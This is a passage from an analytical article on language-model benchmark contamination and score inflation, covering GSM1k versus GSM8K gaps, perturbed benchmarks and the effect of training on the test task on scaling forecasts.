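Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on real training texts whose embeddings were close to those of a benchmark's questions but which were not equivalent to them. This similarity was not enough to raise scores consistently. The MuSR score stayed within 3 points of its starting value, MBPP rose by 2.4 points, and ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%.

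*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that synthetic data can raise a score without closely resembling the test. The researchers took Qwen-generated text that had improved GSM8K scores and split it into samples that were more and less similar to GSM8K problems. Models trained on the two groups improved almost identically. Some synthetic data evidently helps for reasons unrelated to its similarity to the test, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that every gain from synthetic data is inflation.

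A better measure might compare what a model learns from each text. An example's gradient determines the direction in which training on it changes the model's parameters. If a practice question and a test question have similar gradients, training on the first should help with the second, even if they are worded differently. Thankaraj and colleagues found that comparing gradients detects this kind of specialization better than comparing embeddings, though still imperfectly. The method requires access to the model's parameters and training data, so it is mainly useful to developers and to outsiders studying fully open models like Olmo 3.

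### Three outcomes, and which of them a fresh variant exposes

Training on test questions or on close relatives of them can have three outcomes, which differ in how far the gain extends.

| What the model gains | Original test questions | New questions in the same style | Other tests of the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of items | Higher score | No change | No change |
| Skill confined to one benchmark's style | Higher score | Higher score | No change |
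| Skill that carries over | Higher score | Higher score | Higher score |

The gain from training on exact copies of MBPP questions was almost entirely recall. The score rose by 16.6 points on the copied questions and by only 2.4 on the others, while the HumanEval score fell. The gains on MuSR seem to reflect a skill limited to one style of question, since scores rose equally on both halves of the benchmark and hardly at all on TrueDetective.

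However, the evidence that the skill learned for MuSR doesn't carry over to other tests is not very strong. TrueDetective's creators described it as impossible for GPT-3 and challenging for GPT-4, and Olmo 3 scored between 25% and 30% on it regardless of training. A test that hard might not show a moderate improvement in reasoning. ARC-Challenge is an even less suitable comparison for ZebraLogic, since its school science questions have little to do with logic grids. MBPP and HumanEval are the most closely matched pair, since both ask for short Python functions, and training on equivalents for one raised the score on the other by 11.7 points. This surprised the team, which suggests that its varied solutions forced the model to learn something more general.

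A fresh variant in the same style exposes recall but not skill confined to that style, because the new questions reward the same habits as the old ones. The untrained halves show how much difference this makes, since each is in effect a perfectly matched fresh variant. For the models trained on exact copies, the public–fresh gap would have been:

| Benchmark | Rise on the copied questions | Public–fresh gap | Gap as a share of the rise |
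|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 16.6 points | 14.2 points | 86% |
| ZebraLogic | 11.5 points | 5.0 points | 43% |
| MuSR | 21.9 points | 0.6 points | 3% |

All three models had trained on real test questions, but a forecaster relying on the gap between scores on the original test and a fresh variant would have detected most of the inflation in one case and almost none in another. A fresh variant can fail to reveal inflation from leaked questions if the model learns from them how to solve that type of problem as well as the answers.

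*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* states the common rule of thumb that benchmaxxing typically shows up as a high score that doesn't transfer to altered or newly written questions. Poor transfer is a good reason for suspicion, but a model that also does well on close imitations of a benchmark may still be benchmaxxed. The more closely new questions copy the original's style, the better they isolate recall of the original questions, but the less they can show about whether the model's skill is limited to that style.

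*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the gap between scores on GSM8K and on its fresh variant GSM1k could come from memorization, from differences in difficulty that the matching missed, or from overfitting to GSM8K's surface conventions. Scores alone can't distinguish these causes, so a gap doesn't prove recall.

To detect skill that is limited to one style of question, an evaluator has to change the style while testing the same ability, as Factory-GSM does. The evaluator also needs to know how much harder the change makes the questions for models that have not trained on benchmark-adjacent data. If those models lose 5 points on the rewritten test and a suspect model loses 15, only the extra 10 points are evidence of specialization.

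## Do models score lower on fresh questions than on the public benchmark?

In the best-known comparison, some models scored up to about 8 points lower on fresh questions than on the public benchmark, while the strongest models of 2024 scored about the same on both. The fresh questions were GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic problems that Scale AI commissioned in 2024 to match the public benchmark, GSM8K.

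### How Scale AI matched the two tests

Scale AI spent about $180,000 on the problems, paying annotators in the United States $20 to $25 an hour to write them. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems, then wrote a new one that took a set number of steps, used only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and had a positive whole number as its answer. Annotators were not allowed to use chatbots or submit paraphrases. In one finished problem, a guitarist breaks three strings a week, each string costs $3, and the solver has to work out how much he spends in a year. According to Scale AI's *Math*, its leaderboard page for GSM1k, a second group solved every problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem where the two answers differed.

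Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI ran several checks on whether the new questions in GSM1k were as hard as the old ones in GSM8K. In one, people saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem and had to pick the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so they may have done no better than chance. The new problems therefore look much like the old ones, but they could still be harder.

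Another check measured difficulty directly by having annotators solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. But Scale AI says there were 20 annotators, so they solved only about 80 problems from each test, too few to rule out a difference of several percent. The problems that slow people down may also differ from the ones that language models get wrong.

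Finally, the team tested two models whose training text was older than GSM8K and so could not have included it. A large drop on GSM1k would therefore have meant that GSM1k was harder. GPT-2 XL scored 2.1% on GSM8K and 1.7% on GSM1k, and GPT-NeoX-20B scored 5.9% and 5.6%. These small drops are only weak evidence that GSM1k is no harder, because scores this low had little room to fall.

### Why the largest drop changed from 13 points to 8

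Accounts of GSM1k give different figures for its main result. The summary by Zhang and colleagues on Scale AI's website gives drops of up to 13 percentage points, while the abstract of the current paper gives drops of up to 8 points.

The larger figure comes from the paper's first version, published in May 2024. In it, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, a small model trained specifically for mathematics, scored 74.5% on GSM8K and 61.1% on GSM1k. The team revised the results for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, but some charts in the revised paper still show the old scores. One chart shows a drop of more than 9 points for a DeepSeek model, which contradicts the abstract.

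The table compares the two versions for five models. All the scores come from the same prompt, which the team called the alternative prompt.

| Model | GSM8K, May 2024 → revised | GSM1k, May 2024 → revised | Gap, May 2024 → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 78.2% → 82.0% | 64.5% → 74.6% | 13.7 → 7.4 points |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 42.3% → 42.6% | 36.2% → 36.8% | 6.1 → 5.8 points |
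| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 88.5% → 89.0% | 84.3% → 88.2% | 4.2 → 0.8 points |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 80.1% → 80.7% | 76.3% → 80.0% | 3.8 → 0.7 points |
| GPT-4 | 91.9% → 91.9% | 90.4% → 92.7% | 1.5 → −0.8 points |

Apart from Math-Shepherd's, the GSM8K scores barely changed, but several GSM1k scores rose by 2 to 4 points, most likely because the team changed the questions or answers in GSM1k. The revised paper says the earlier version's list of sample questions mistakenly included some from a nonfinal version of the test. If the scored test also contained such questions, they could account for much of the change.

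Phi-3-mini's GSM1k score rose by 3.7 points, or about 45 of the test's 1,205 questions. A few dozen faulty questions in a fresh test can therefore make a model score lower on it than on the public benchmark, even if the model has never seen that benchmark.

### Which models scored lower

Zhang and colleagues describe a model as overfit if it does better on GSM8K than on GSM1k. They found that Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models were overfit at almost every size. Frontier models, the most capable at the time, showed little or no sign of overfitting.

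In the revised results for the alternative prompt, the pattern is similar but the gaps are modest.

| Models | Number tested | Average gap | Range of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 6 | 2.3 points | −0.5 to 5.0 |
| CodeLlama (Meta's programming models) | 11 | 2.0 points | −0.4 to 5.6 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | 0.9 points | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| Gemini (Google) | 4 | 0.9 points | −1.4 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude | 8 | −1.0 points | −2.4 to 0.6 |

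Even the models with the largest gaps could solve many new problems. Math-Shepherd scored 7.4 points lower on the fresh questions but still answered 74.6% of them correctly. Phi-2, which has fewer than 3 billion parameters, answered 51.8% correctly. Most of these models' GSM8K performance therefore carries over to unseen arithmetic problems, although it might not carry over to problems in a different style.

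The gap also depends on the prompt. For its main results, the team put five worked examples from GSM8K's training portion before each question. An alternative prompt uses eight examples from elsewhere and asks for the answer in a different format. In the May 2024 results, switching to this prompt reduced the average gap by about 1 point and one Mixtral model's gap from 9.2 points to 1.9.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GSM8K examples in the prompt may lead a model to recall memorized GSM8K material. To test this, they put GSM8K examples into the alternative format. The results varied considerably, even with the choice of examples, so the effect of recall is hard to separate from ordinary sensitivity to the prompt.

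Automatic marking is another source of error, and a severe marking failure can hide a large gap. In the May 2024 results, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL scored 18.5% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and 75.4% with the alternative one, presumably because the marking program could not find most of the model's answers in the standard format. The model's gap was −2.2 points with the standard prompt and 10.8 with the alternative one.

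The way a model is prompted and marked can also create a gap. An April 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had a gap of 3.5 points with the alternative prompt. When people marked its answers to the standard prompt, it scored 90.4% on GSM8K and 90.5% on GSM1k. Claude 3 Opus's GSM8K score rose from about 80% to 95.5% when people did the marking, but its gap stayed close to zero.

### How large a gap has to be

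Two tests of equal difficulty will still give slightly different scores, because each contains only a sample of the questions its authors could have written. If p₁ and p₂ are a model's scores on the two tests, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, the standard error of the gap is

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, according to *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), and GSM1k has 1,205. The table shows the standard error of the gap between the two scores for a model whose true accuracy is the same on both, and the range that would contain 95% of gaps if chance were the only cause.

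| Score on both tests | Standard error of the gap | 95% range from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 points | −3.9 to 3.9 |
| 80% | 1.6 points | −3.1 to 3.1 |
| 90% | 1.2 points | −2.3 to 2.3 |
| 95% | 0.9 points | −1.7 to 1.7 |

A gap of 2 or 3 points in a single model of moderate ability is therefore weak evidence. None of the ten Mistral gaps in the revised results would be statistically significant on its own. The evidence for the Mistral family is that eight of the ten gaps are positive.

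Looking at many models together gives somewhat clearer evidence. Of the 63 models with revised scores for the alternative prompt, 16 had a positive gap large enough that luck would produce it less than one time in twenty, whereas luck alone should produce about three such models. The average gap across all 63 was 1.5 points.

However, every model answered the same questions, so these are not 63 independent tests. If GSM1k happened to contain slightly harder problems than GSM8K, nearly all the gaps would grow together, and adding more models would not average this out. Averaging it out requires more questions, and halving the standard error requires four times as many.

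### Does memorization explain the gaps?

If leaked questions caused the gaps, the models with the largest gaps should also be the ones most familiar with the text of GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the probability that each model assigns to the text. For a benchmark question split into tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, they calculated

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ),

where c is the number of characters. Dividing by characters makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. A model that has trained on a passage tends to give it a higher value.

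Models with a higher log-probability per character tended to have larger gaps. Each extra percentage point of gap went with an increase of about 0.012 in that log-probability. The abstract gives a Spearman r² of 0.36, which would mean that familiarity with the text accounts for about a third of the variation in how the models rank by gap.

The true r² may be lower than 0.36, because the body of the paper gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, which would make r² 0.13. The poster that Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS omits the Spearman figure and reports Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, as 0.29. A τ of that size usually goes with a Spearman correlation of about 0.4, so 0.36 is more likely to be the correlation than its square. In either case, most of the variation has some other source.

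Some models don't fit the memorization explanation. Of all the models tested, Mixtral-8x22B assigned GSM8K the lowest probability and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their gaps were similar. Instruction tuning evidently changes these probabilities for reasons unrelated to leaked questions. The Llemma models also assigned GSM8K high probability but had almost no gap. Their developers, who publish the training data, had found a very small number of GSM8K questions in it, too few to matter.

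Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned GSM8K a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that graded each step of its solutions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grader passed on information about the right reasoning for GSM8K problems, but not the problems themselves. More generally, they suggest that training on data similar to the benchmark and choosing checkpoints by benchmark score could cause gaps without contamination.

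### Why frontier models had almost no gap

Zhang and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the frontier results. Frontier models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen GSM8K, or their developers may be more careful to keep test questions out of the training data.

The first explanation fits the inflation formula. In the earlier example, a leak added only 0.8 points to a score of 95%, which is less than the standard error of the gap at that level, so GSM1k could not detect a leak like that. The second explanation is about what developers did. The scores can't confirm it, because a careful developer and a careless one with a strong enough model would get the same result.

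A gap close to zero therefore doesn't rule out contamination or other targeting in these models, but it does limit how much they could have gained by recalling particular GSM8K answers. For the GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, that gain was probably no more than a point or two.

### Was the new test simply harder?

The main objection to GSM1k is that a model could score lower because the new questions are slightly harder, or harder in a way the checks missed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, cautions that the GSM1k results do not rule out every explanation other than contamination.

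The clean frontier results don't answer the objection, because a small difference in difficulty would hardly affect a model near 100%. Suppose GSM1k were hard enough to lower a model's score from 50% to 46%. If the extra difficulty reduced every model's odds of success by the same proportion, a model at 95% would fall only to 94.2%. The weaker models would then appear overfit and the frontier models clean, even if no developer had targeted the benchmark.

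Some of the results look as if GSM1k is slightly harder than GSM8K. Of the 17 models that scored between 40% and 70% on GSM8K in the revised results, 15 scored lower on GSM1k, and the average drop across all 17 was 2.5 points. Pythia-12B, which trained on the same collection of text as GPT-NeoX-20B, scored 4.9% on GSM8K and 3.0% on GSM1k, a gap about 2.6 times its standard error. Leaked questions can't explain that gap, because the text was older than GSM8K. The gap may be luck, given how many models the team tested, but a slightly harder test would also produce it.

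### The ImageNet precedent

Computer vision researchers had already faced this problem. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Developers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet images for years, so many people expected the new test to reveal overfitting.

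Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images but kept almost the same order. A 1-point lead on the old test became, on average, a lead of slightly more than 1 point on the new one. If the gains had come from overfitting, the leads of later, more heavily tuned models should have shrunk. The pattern suggested that the new images were harder for all the models. On a set of new images chosen because people found them especially easy to label, models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test.

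The new images were harder than the originals, even though the team had tried to match them. It had asked crowd workers whether each candidate image showed the object named in its label, then chose images with the same rates of agreement as the originals. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that this method introduces a bias. Only a handful of workers judged each image, so some poor images got high agreement by luck, and this happened more often in the new pool because it had more poor images to begin with. Correcting for this reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to about 3.6.

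The ImageNet results suggest a way to tell whether scores fall because the new test is harder or because training targeted the old one. If the new test is only harder, models with the same score on the old test should drop by about the same amount. The table applies this check to GSM1k, using revised scores for six models that scored between 80% and 82% on GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
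| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.0% | 74.6% | 7.4 points |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 81.8% | 78.3% | 3.5 points |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 80.7% | 80.0% | 0.7 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.0% | 80.8% | 0.2 points |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.8% | 80.7% | 0.1 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.5% | 84.9% | −3.4 points |

A forecaster who saw only the GSM8K column would rate these models as equal, but their scores on new problems differ by more than 10 points. Extra difficulty shared by all the models can't explain that, so the differences between models are better evidence of targeting than the size of any one gap. But targeting may not explain all of the differences. Llama 3 70B has a negative gap of about twice the standard error, which targeting GSM8K would not produce, so other causes, such as the prompt format, can evidently shift a gap by 3 points.

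An independent check of the matching would also help. *Excess Separability* proposes training a simple classifier to tell GSM8K questions from GSM1k questions by their superficial features alone. If the classifier could do no better than 50% accuracy, the two sets would be well matched in those features. This would be stricter than asking people to spot the odd one out, because a classifier can detect small statistical differences that people overlook. But it would not show that the two sets require equally difficult reasoning.

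### Altering the original questions

An evaluator can alter the old questions instead of writing new ones. Each altered question is based on an original, so the two can be compared and most of the difficulty carries over. How useful the comparison is to a forecaster depends on the kind of change.

The smallest change is to reword the questions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* includes a version of GSM8K in which a language model has reworded every question but kept the numbers and the answer. Rewording adds little difficulty, so a drop in score would suggest that the tested model had memorized the original text. The lack of a drop would be weaker evidence against memorization, because a model can connect a reworded question with a memorized answer, as Singh's experiment with invented codes showed.

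*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested whether models had memorized questions from GSM8K. Falcon3-3B-Instruct, a small open model, had a contamination score of 78.1%, compared with 1.3% for Pythia-1.4B, whose training text is older than the benchmark. After a minimal change to the wording, the contamination score was 0.0% for every model. These results are strong evidence that newer small models have trained on GSM8K's text. The paper also attributes many of their correct answers to memory, but this does not follow, because a model can memorize a question and still be able to work out the answer.

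*RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes a system that automatically rewrites benchmark questions in several ways, including changing a sentence so that the problem needs a different calculation. Every model scored lower on average on the altered GSM8K questions than on the originals, and the drop was greatest when the calculation changed. In most of those cases, even a model's best result across ten sets of altered questions was below its score on the original test.

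These effects are larger than most of the GSM1k gaps, but the objection that the new questions may be harder is also stronger here. An extra sentence that changes the calculation may add a step or make the question harder to understand, and then a model with no exposure to GSM8K would also do worse.

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, each in two ways. The simple edit left the original solution method intact, while the hard edit changed the problem just enough that the method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the hard edits than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Models lost far less on the simple edits.

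The small drops on simple edits suggest that these models were not mainly reciting answers. The large drops on hard edits have at least two causes. The new problems often need more advanced mathematics, which would lower anyone's score. Huang and colleagues also found models applying the familiar method to problems where it no longer worked, a sign that their skill was too closely tied to the original questions.

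Models could score lower on altered questions because the changes made the questions harder. This is least likely when the change is small, but small changes also produce the smallest drops in score. Larger changes require a comparison with models that have not trained for the benchmark, and few recent models would qualify, because text from GSM8K and MATH is now common in training data.

### What GSM1k can still show

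Scale AI at first published only 50 of the GSM1k questions, so that developers could not train on the rest, and promised to release the full set by June 2025. It seems to have done so. Its *gsm1k* dataset on Hugging Face has more than 1,000 items and includes a file from about March 2025, and the dataset was public by February 2026. Scale AI's leaderboard page still lists only 50 questions as public.

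GSM1k's release limits what the test can show about newer models. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes GSM1k as having "zero possibility" of appearing in existing training data, which may have been true in 2024 but is no longer safe to assume. A model trained on both tests could score equally well on both and show no gap. Training on leaked GSM1k questions would normally shrink the gap, so a positive gap in a recent model is still informative and may be an underestimate.

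The same paper reports one such result for SDAR-Chat, a group of general-purpose chat models that sometimes beat the researchers' own reasoning-trained models on GSM8K. Both groups are diffusion language models, which fill in blocks of text instead of writing one token at a time. The SDAR-Chat models scored up to 88.4% on GSM8K, but 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k. At that level the standard error is about 1.3 points, so chance could explain the smallest drop but not the largest. The researchers had an interest in finding a flaw in the competing models' scores, but lower scores on GSM1k fit the earlier pattern for small open models.

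Frontier models score close to the maximum on this test. When Scale AI retired its leaderboard in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was first at 96.6%, GPT-4o had 95.7% and Llama 3.1 405B had 95.6%. These scores are higher than the ones in the paper because people picked out the final answers by hand. Each score has a margin of error of about 1 point, so the test can't reliably rank the three models.

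When a model scores 96%, the gap between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores is very little evidence about targeting, because even a complete leak could add at most 4 points. GSM1k is still useful for testing small models that score well below 100%, and for judging how much of the progress on GSM8K up to 2024 was real. To check the gains of newer frontier models, forecasters need fresh questions that those models still often get wrong.

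## Why did newer models beat the compute trend on MMLU and GSM8K?

Newer models did better mainly because their developers had trained them for those kinds of task, according to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. At the same pretraining compute, base models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and about 19 points higher on GSM8K. Both leads disappeared after the team gave every model the same training for the task. This explanation is well supported for MMLU but less certain for GSM8K, because the added training could also have taught the older models mathematics they didn't know.

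### Measuring the lead

The team tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, about 20 of them from after November 2023. They chose models with known numbers of training tokens, so that they could estimate compute, and fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The model's accuracy on the benchmark |
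| C | Its pretraining compute |
| r | The score from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and about 0% on GSM8K |
| c_e | The point on the log-compute scale where scores start to rise above guessing |
| α | How fast accuracy rises with log compute after that point |
| N | 1 for a newer model, 0 for an older one |
| θ | The average number of points by which newer models beat older ones at equal compute |
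| ε | Whatever the other terms don't explain about an individual model |

For example, suppose MMLU scores start to rise at 10²² FLOPs and gain 20 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and θ is 7 points. At 10²³ FLOPs, the equation predicts a score of 25 + 20 = 45% for an older model and 52% for a newer one. An older model would need about 2.2 times as much compute to reach 52%.

θ is therefore close to an average forecast residual for the newer models, with the older models as the comparison group. The only difference is that the team fitted the slope α to both groups together, while a forecaster in 2023 would have had only the older models.

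The newer models' lead, θ, was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both leads were statistically significant, even though the team treated each model family as a single group when calculating uncertainty, since models that share a recipe are not independent evidence. The date used to separate older from newer models matters little. Moving it to September 2023 gives leads of 7.4 and 15.8 points, and moving it to January 2024 gives 5.6 and 14.6.

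### Giving every model the same practice

Outsiders can't see how much each developer trained on the test task, and retraining 56 models on identical data would cost far too much. The team instead fine-tuned all the models on the same task data, hoping that those with less prior training on the task would catch up.

The training data for MMLU consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training portions of other benchmarks. The data for GSM8K combined two public collections of mathematics problems, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, with about 600,000 examples (200 million tokens). Each model was trained on the data three times. Even counting all three passes, the mathematics data amounts to only 0.03% of the text used to pretrain Llama 2 7B.

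When the team refitted the equation, θ was within about half a point of zero on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant. Many older models had risen from guessing to scores at least 10 points higher after the practice. Newer models had gained much less, as one would expect if they had already trained on similar exercises.

### Recreating the lead in older models

If training on the test task caused the newer models' lead, giving that training to only some of the older models should produce a similar lead. The team made fine-tuned copies of all but the smallest older models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These leads are slightly larger than those of the newer models, perhaps because not every newer model had trained on the test task. When the team then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference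 fell to less than a point.

The team also trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones using only their compute and benchmark score. It was right 64.6% of the time for MMLU and 73.9% for GSM8K, compared with 50% for guessing. After the team trained the older models on 64,000 practice examples, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2% and 52.5%, because the older models now scored about as well as newer ones for the same compute. The experiment shows that this kind of practice is enough to produce the newer models' lead, but other changes in training could have had the same effect.

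### The same questions in two formats

Stronger evidence comes from changing the format of a benchmark's questions. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense by asking how a described situation continues. Each question in both has four possible answers, but the usual evaluation, called a cloze evaluation, doesn't show them to the model. For example, the evaluator gives the model only the question of which gas plants take in to make sugar, then checks which of "carbon dioxide", "oxygen", "nitrogen" and "helium" the model assigns the highest probability. MMLU normally lists the options with letters, and the model has to pick a letter.

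Newer and older models differed by no more than 1.2 points on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag when the questions were in cloze form, and neither difference was significant. When the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's style, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC-Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning every model on the multiple-choice data removed these leads too.

The team then did the reverse with MMLU, putting its questions in cloze form. The newer models' lead of about 7 points shrank to a difference of less than a point. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not seem to know more.

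Leaked answers are a poor fit for this result. A model that had memorized "carbon dioxide" as the answer should assign those words a higher probability with or without a list of options, so a leak should produce a lead in both formats. If the leaked copies included the lettered options, a model might have memorized only the letter "B", which would help only in the multiple-choice format. But then practising on different questions should not have let the older models catch up, because it could not have taught them the leaked letters.

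Research also suggests that knowing an answer and choosing it from a list are separate skills. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became able to use facts in different tasks during training. The model could complete sentences with the facts after about 70,000 training steps and answer open questions after 85,000, but it could not answer multiple-choice questions until after 99,000. A negated form of multiple choice took until step 868,000.

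GSM8K has no answer options to remove, so comparing formats can't rule out leaked answers there. The best evidence against a large effect is GSM1k, where scores averaged only 1.5 points lower than on GSM8K, far less than the 19-point lead.

### Newer benchmarks and chat models

In June 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, changed the benchmarks on its public leaderboard, partly because of concerns about contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their models on five of the new benchmarks, and the newer models led on all of them. The leads were smaller in points than on MMLU and GSM8K, partly because the tests were harder and the scores were closer together. The table therefore gives each lead as a share of the difference between the best and worst models' scores. On this measure, the newer models led by 15.3% on MMLU and 25.0% on GSM8K.

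| Benchmark | Lead as a share of the range | After the same fine-tuning for all models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 14.5% | At most 0.2 points, not significant |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 12.1% | At most 0.2 points, not significant |
| BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks) | 9.7% | Down 40% to 1.5 points, not significant |
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU with ten options) | 13.7% | Down 19% to 2.4 points, still significant |
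| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 10.0% | Down 33%, still above 1 point and significant |

The leaderboard's maintainers described GPQA and MuSR as free of contamination because access to GPQA's questions was restricted and MuSR was new. Newer models still led on both, and training models on unrelated multiple-choice questions removed that lead. Keeping test questions secret or writing new ones therefore doesn't stop developers from preparing a model for the type of test.

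The leads that survived on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 could reflect real progress, or the practice data may have matched those tests poorly. Most of the multiple-choice practice questions had four options, so the models had little practice at answering "E" or "G". When the team randomly removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. But 1.6 points is two-thirds of that lead, and a non-significant result doesn't show that the true difference is zero. For MATH Level 5, the team points out that the practice data contained much less mathematical notation than the test, but it did not check whether this explains the lead.

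The team repeated the main comparison with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models and found the same pattern, though the newer models had a smaller lead. Instruction-tuning data often includes questions from benchmarks' official training sets, so even the older chat models had probably been trained on some of them. Developers of early chat models such as Llama 2 Chat cared more about whether people liked the answers than about benchmark scores. By 2024, developers were also using post-training to raise those scores.

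### Progress per unit of compute

Forecasters often look at the best score any model has achieved with a given amount of compute. Plotted against compute, these scores form a frontier, and the area between an old frontier and a new one measures how much developers have improved. After the shared practice, the area gained since November 2023 shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, so more than 80% of the apparent progress at the frontier disappeared on each benchmark.

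The same fine-tuning also shrank the differences between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5, whose developers included instruction data in pretraining, looked clearly better than Llama 2 at the same compute. Pythia, whose training text probably contained little task data, scored no better than guessing at any size. After fine-tuning, the scores of all three families rose with compute in much the same way.

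Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that "high-quality" pretraining datasets also owe some of their success to task data. The best dataset in one data-selection competition, DCLM-Baseline, was built with a filter that used a popular post-training dataset as its example of good text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more explicit way to select such data. The researchers trained a classifier to predict which web documents most resemble benchmark examples, then kept the top-scoring 10% of the tokens.

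Some of the progress since 2023 doesn't appear on a plot of score against compute. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B after a similar amount of pretraining compute, but with about a ninth of the parameters. That makes it much cheaper to run, even though its developer didn't get a higher score from the same training budget.

### How practice moves the forecast curve

Practice also changes the shape of the scaling curve. The team fine-tuned the older models on increasing amounts of multiple-choice data and fitted the MMLU trend at each stage. The last column gives R², the share of variation in scores that a straight line against log compute explains.

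| Practice examples | Compute at which scores start to rise | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 0.95 |

Practice on 64,000 questions lowered the starting point by a factor of 23. If a forecaster had fitted a curve to small, unpractised models, which all score about 25% on MMLU, a practised model of the same size would look like a breakthrough. Researchers call this kind of sudden rise emergence, and some attribute it to all-or-nothing marking. But on MMLU the rise was still sharp when measured with the Brier score, which takes account of how confident a model is in each answer.

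To get a more predictable curve, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that forecasters either use cloze evaluations for multiple-choice benchmarks or fine-tune all the models on the same task data before fitting the curve. The second method predicts a fine-tuned model's score, which may differ from the score the developer would report at release.

### What shared training does to rankings

If models differ in how much they have practised, their ranking on one benchmark may be a poor guide to their ranking on another. In the original study, models moved an average of 7.7 places out of 56 on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU after equal practice. The largest moves were 21 and 16 places, respectively.

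Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set at three learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which left 1,464 fine-tuned models.

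Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without fine-tuning, τ averaged 0.52 across pairs of benchmarks, so about 76% of model pairs kept their order from one benchmark to another. With fine-tuning, it averaged 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, a much weaker form of preparation, raised the overall average only to 0.61.

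Before fine-tuning, a single factor explained 70% of the variation in Zhang and colleagues' scores, and afterwards it explained 86%. Among Qwen models alone, its share rose from 74% to 93%. The smaller factors in observational scaling laws, which other researchers had interpreted as separate abilities such as reasoning or coding, may therefore partly reflect which tests each developer had prepared for.

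Agreement between rankings doesn't prove they are right. The main factor rises with pretraining compute, so some of the agreement probably comes from larger models scoring higher on every benchmark. The method also measures what a model could do after adaptation, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential, and they recommend it as a supplement to ordinary testing. It can't be used with many recent benchmarks because they have no training portion, and it is hard to use with some commercial models because their developers don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune them.

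### Could the fine-tuning have hidden real progress?

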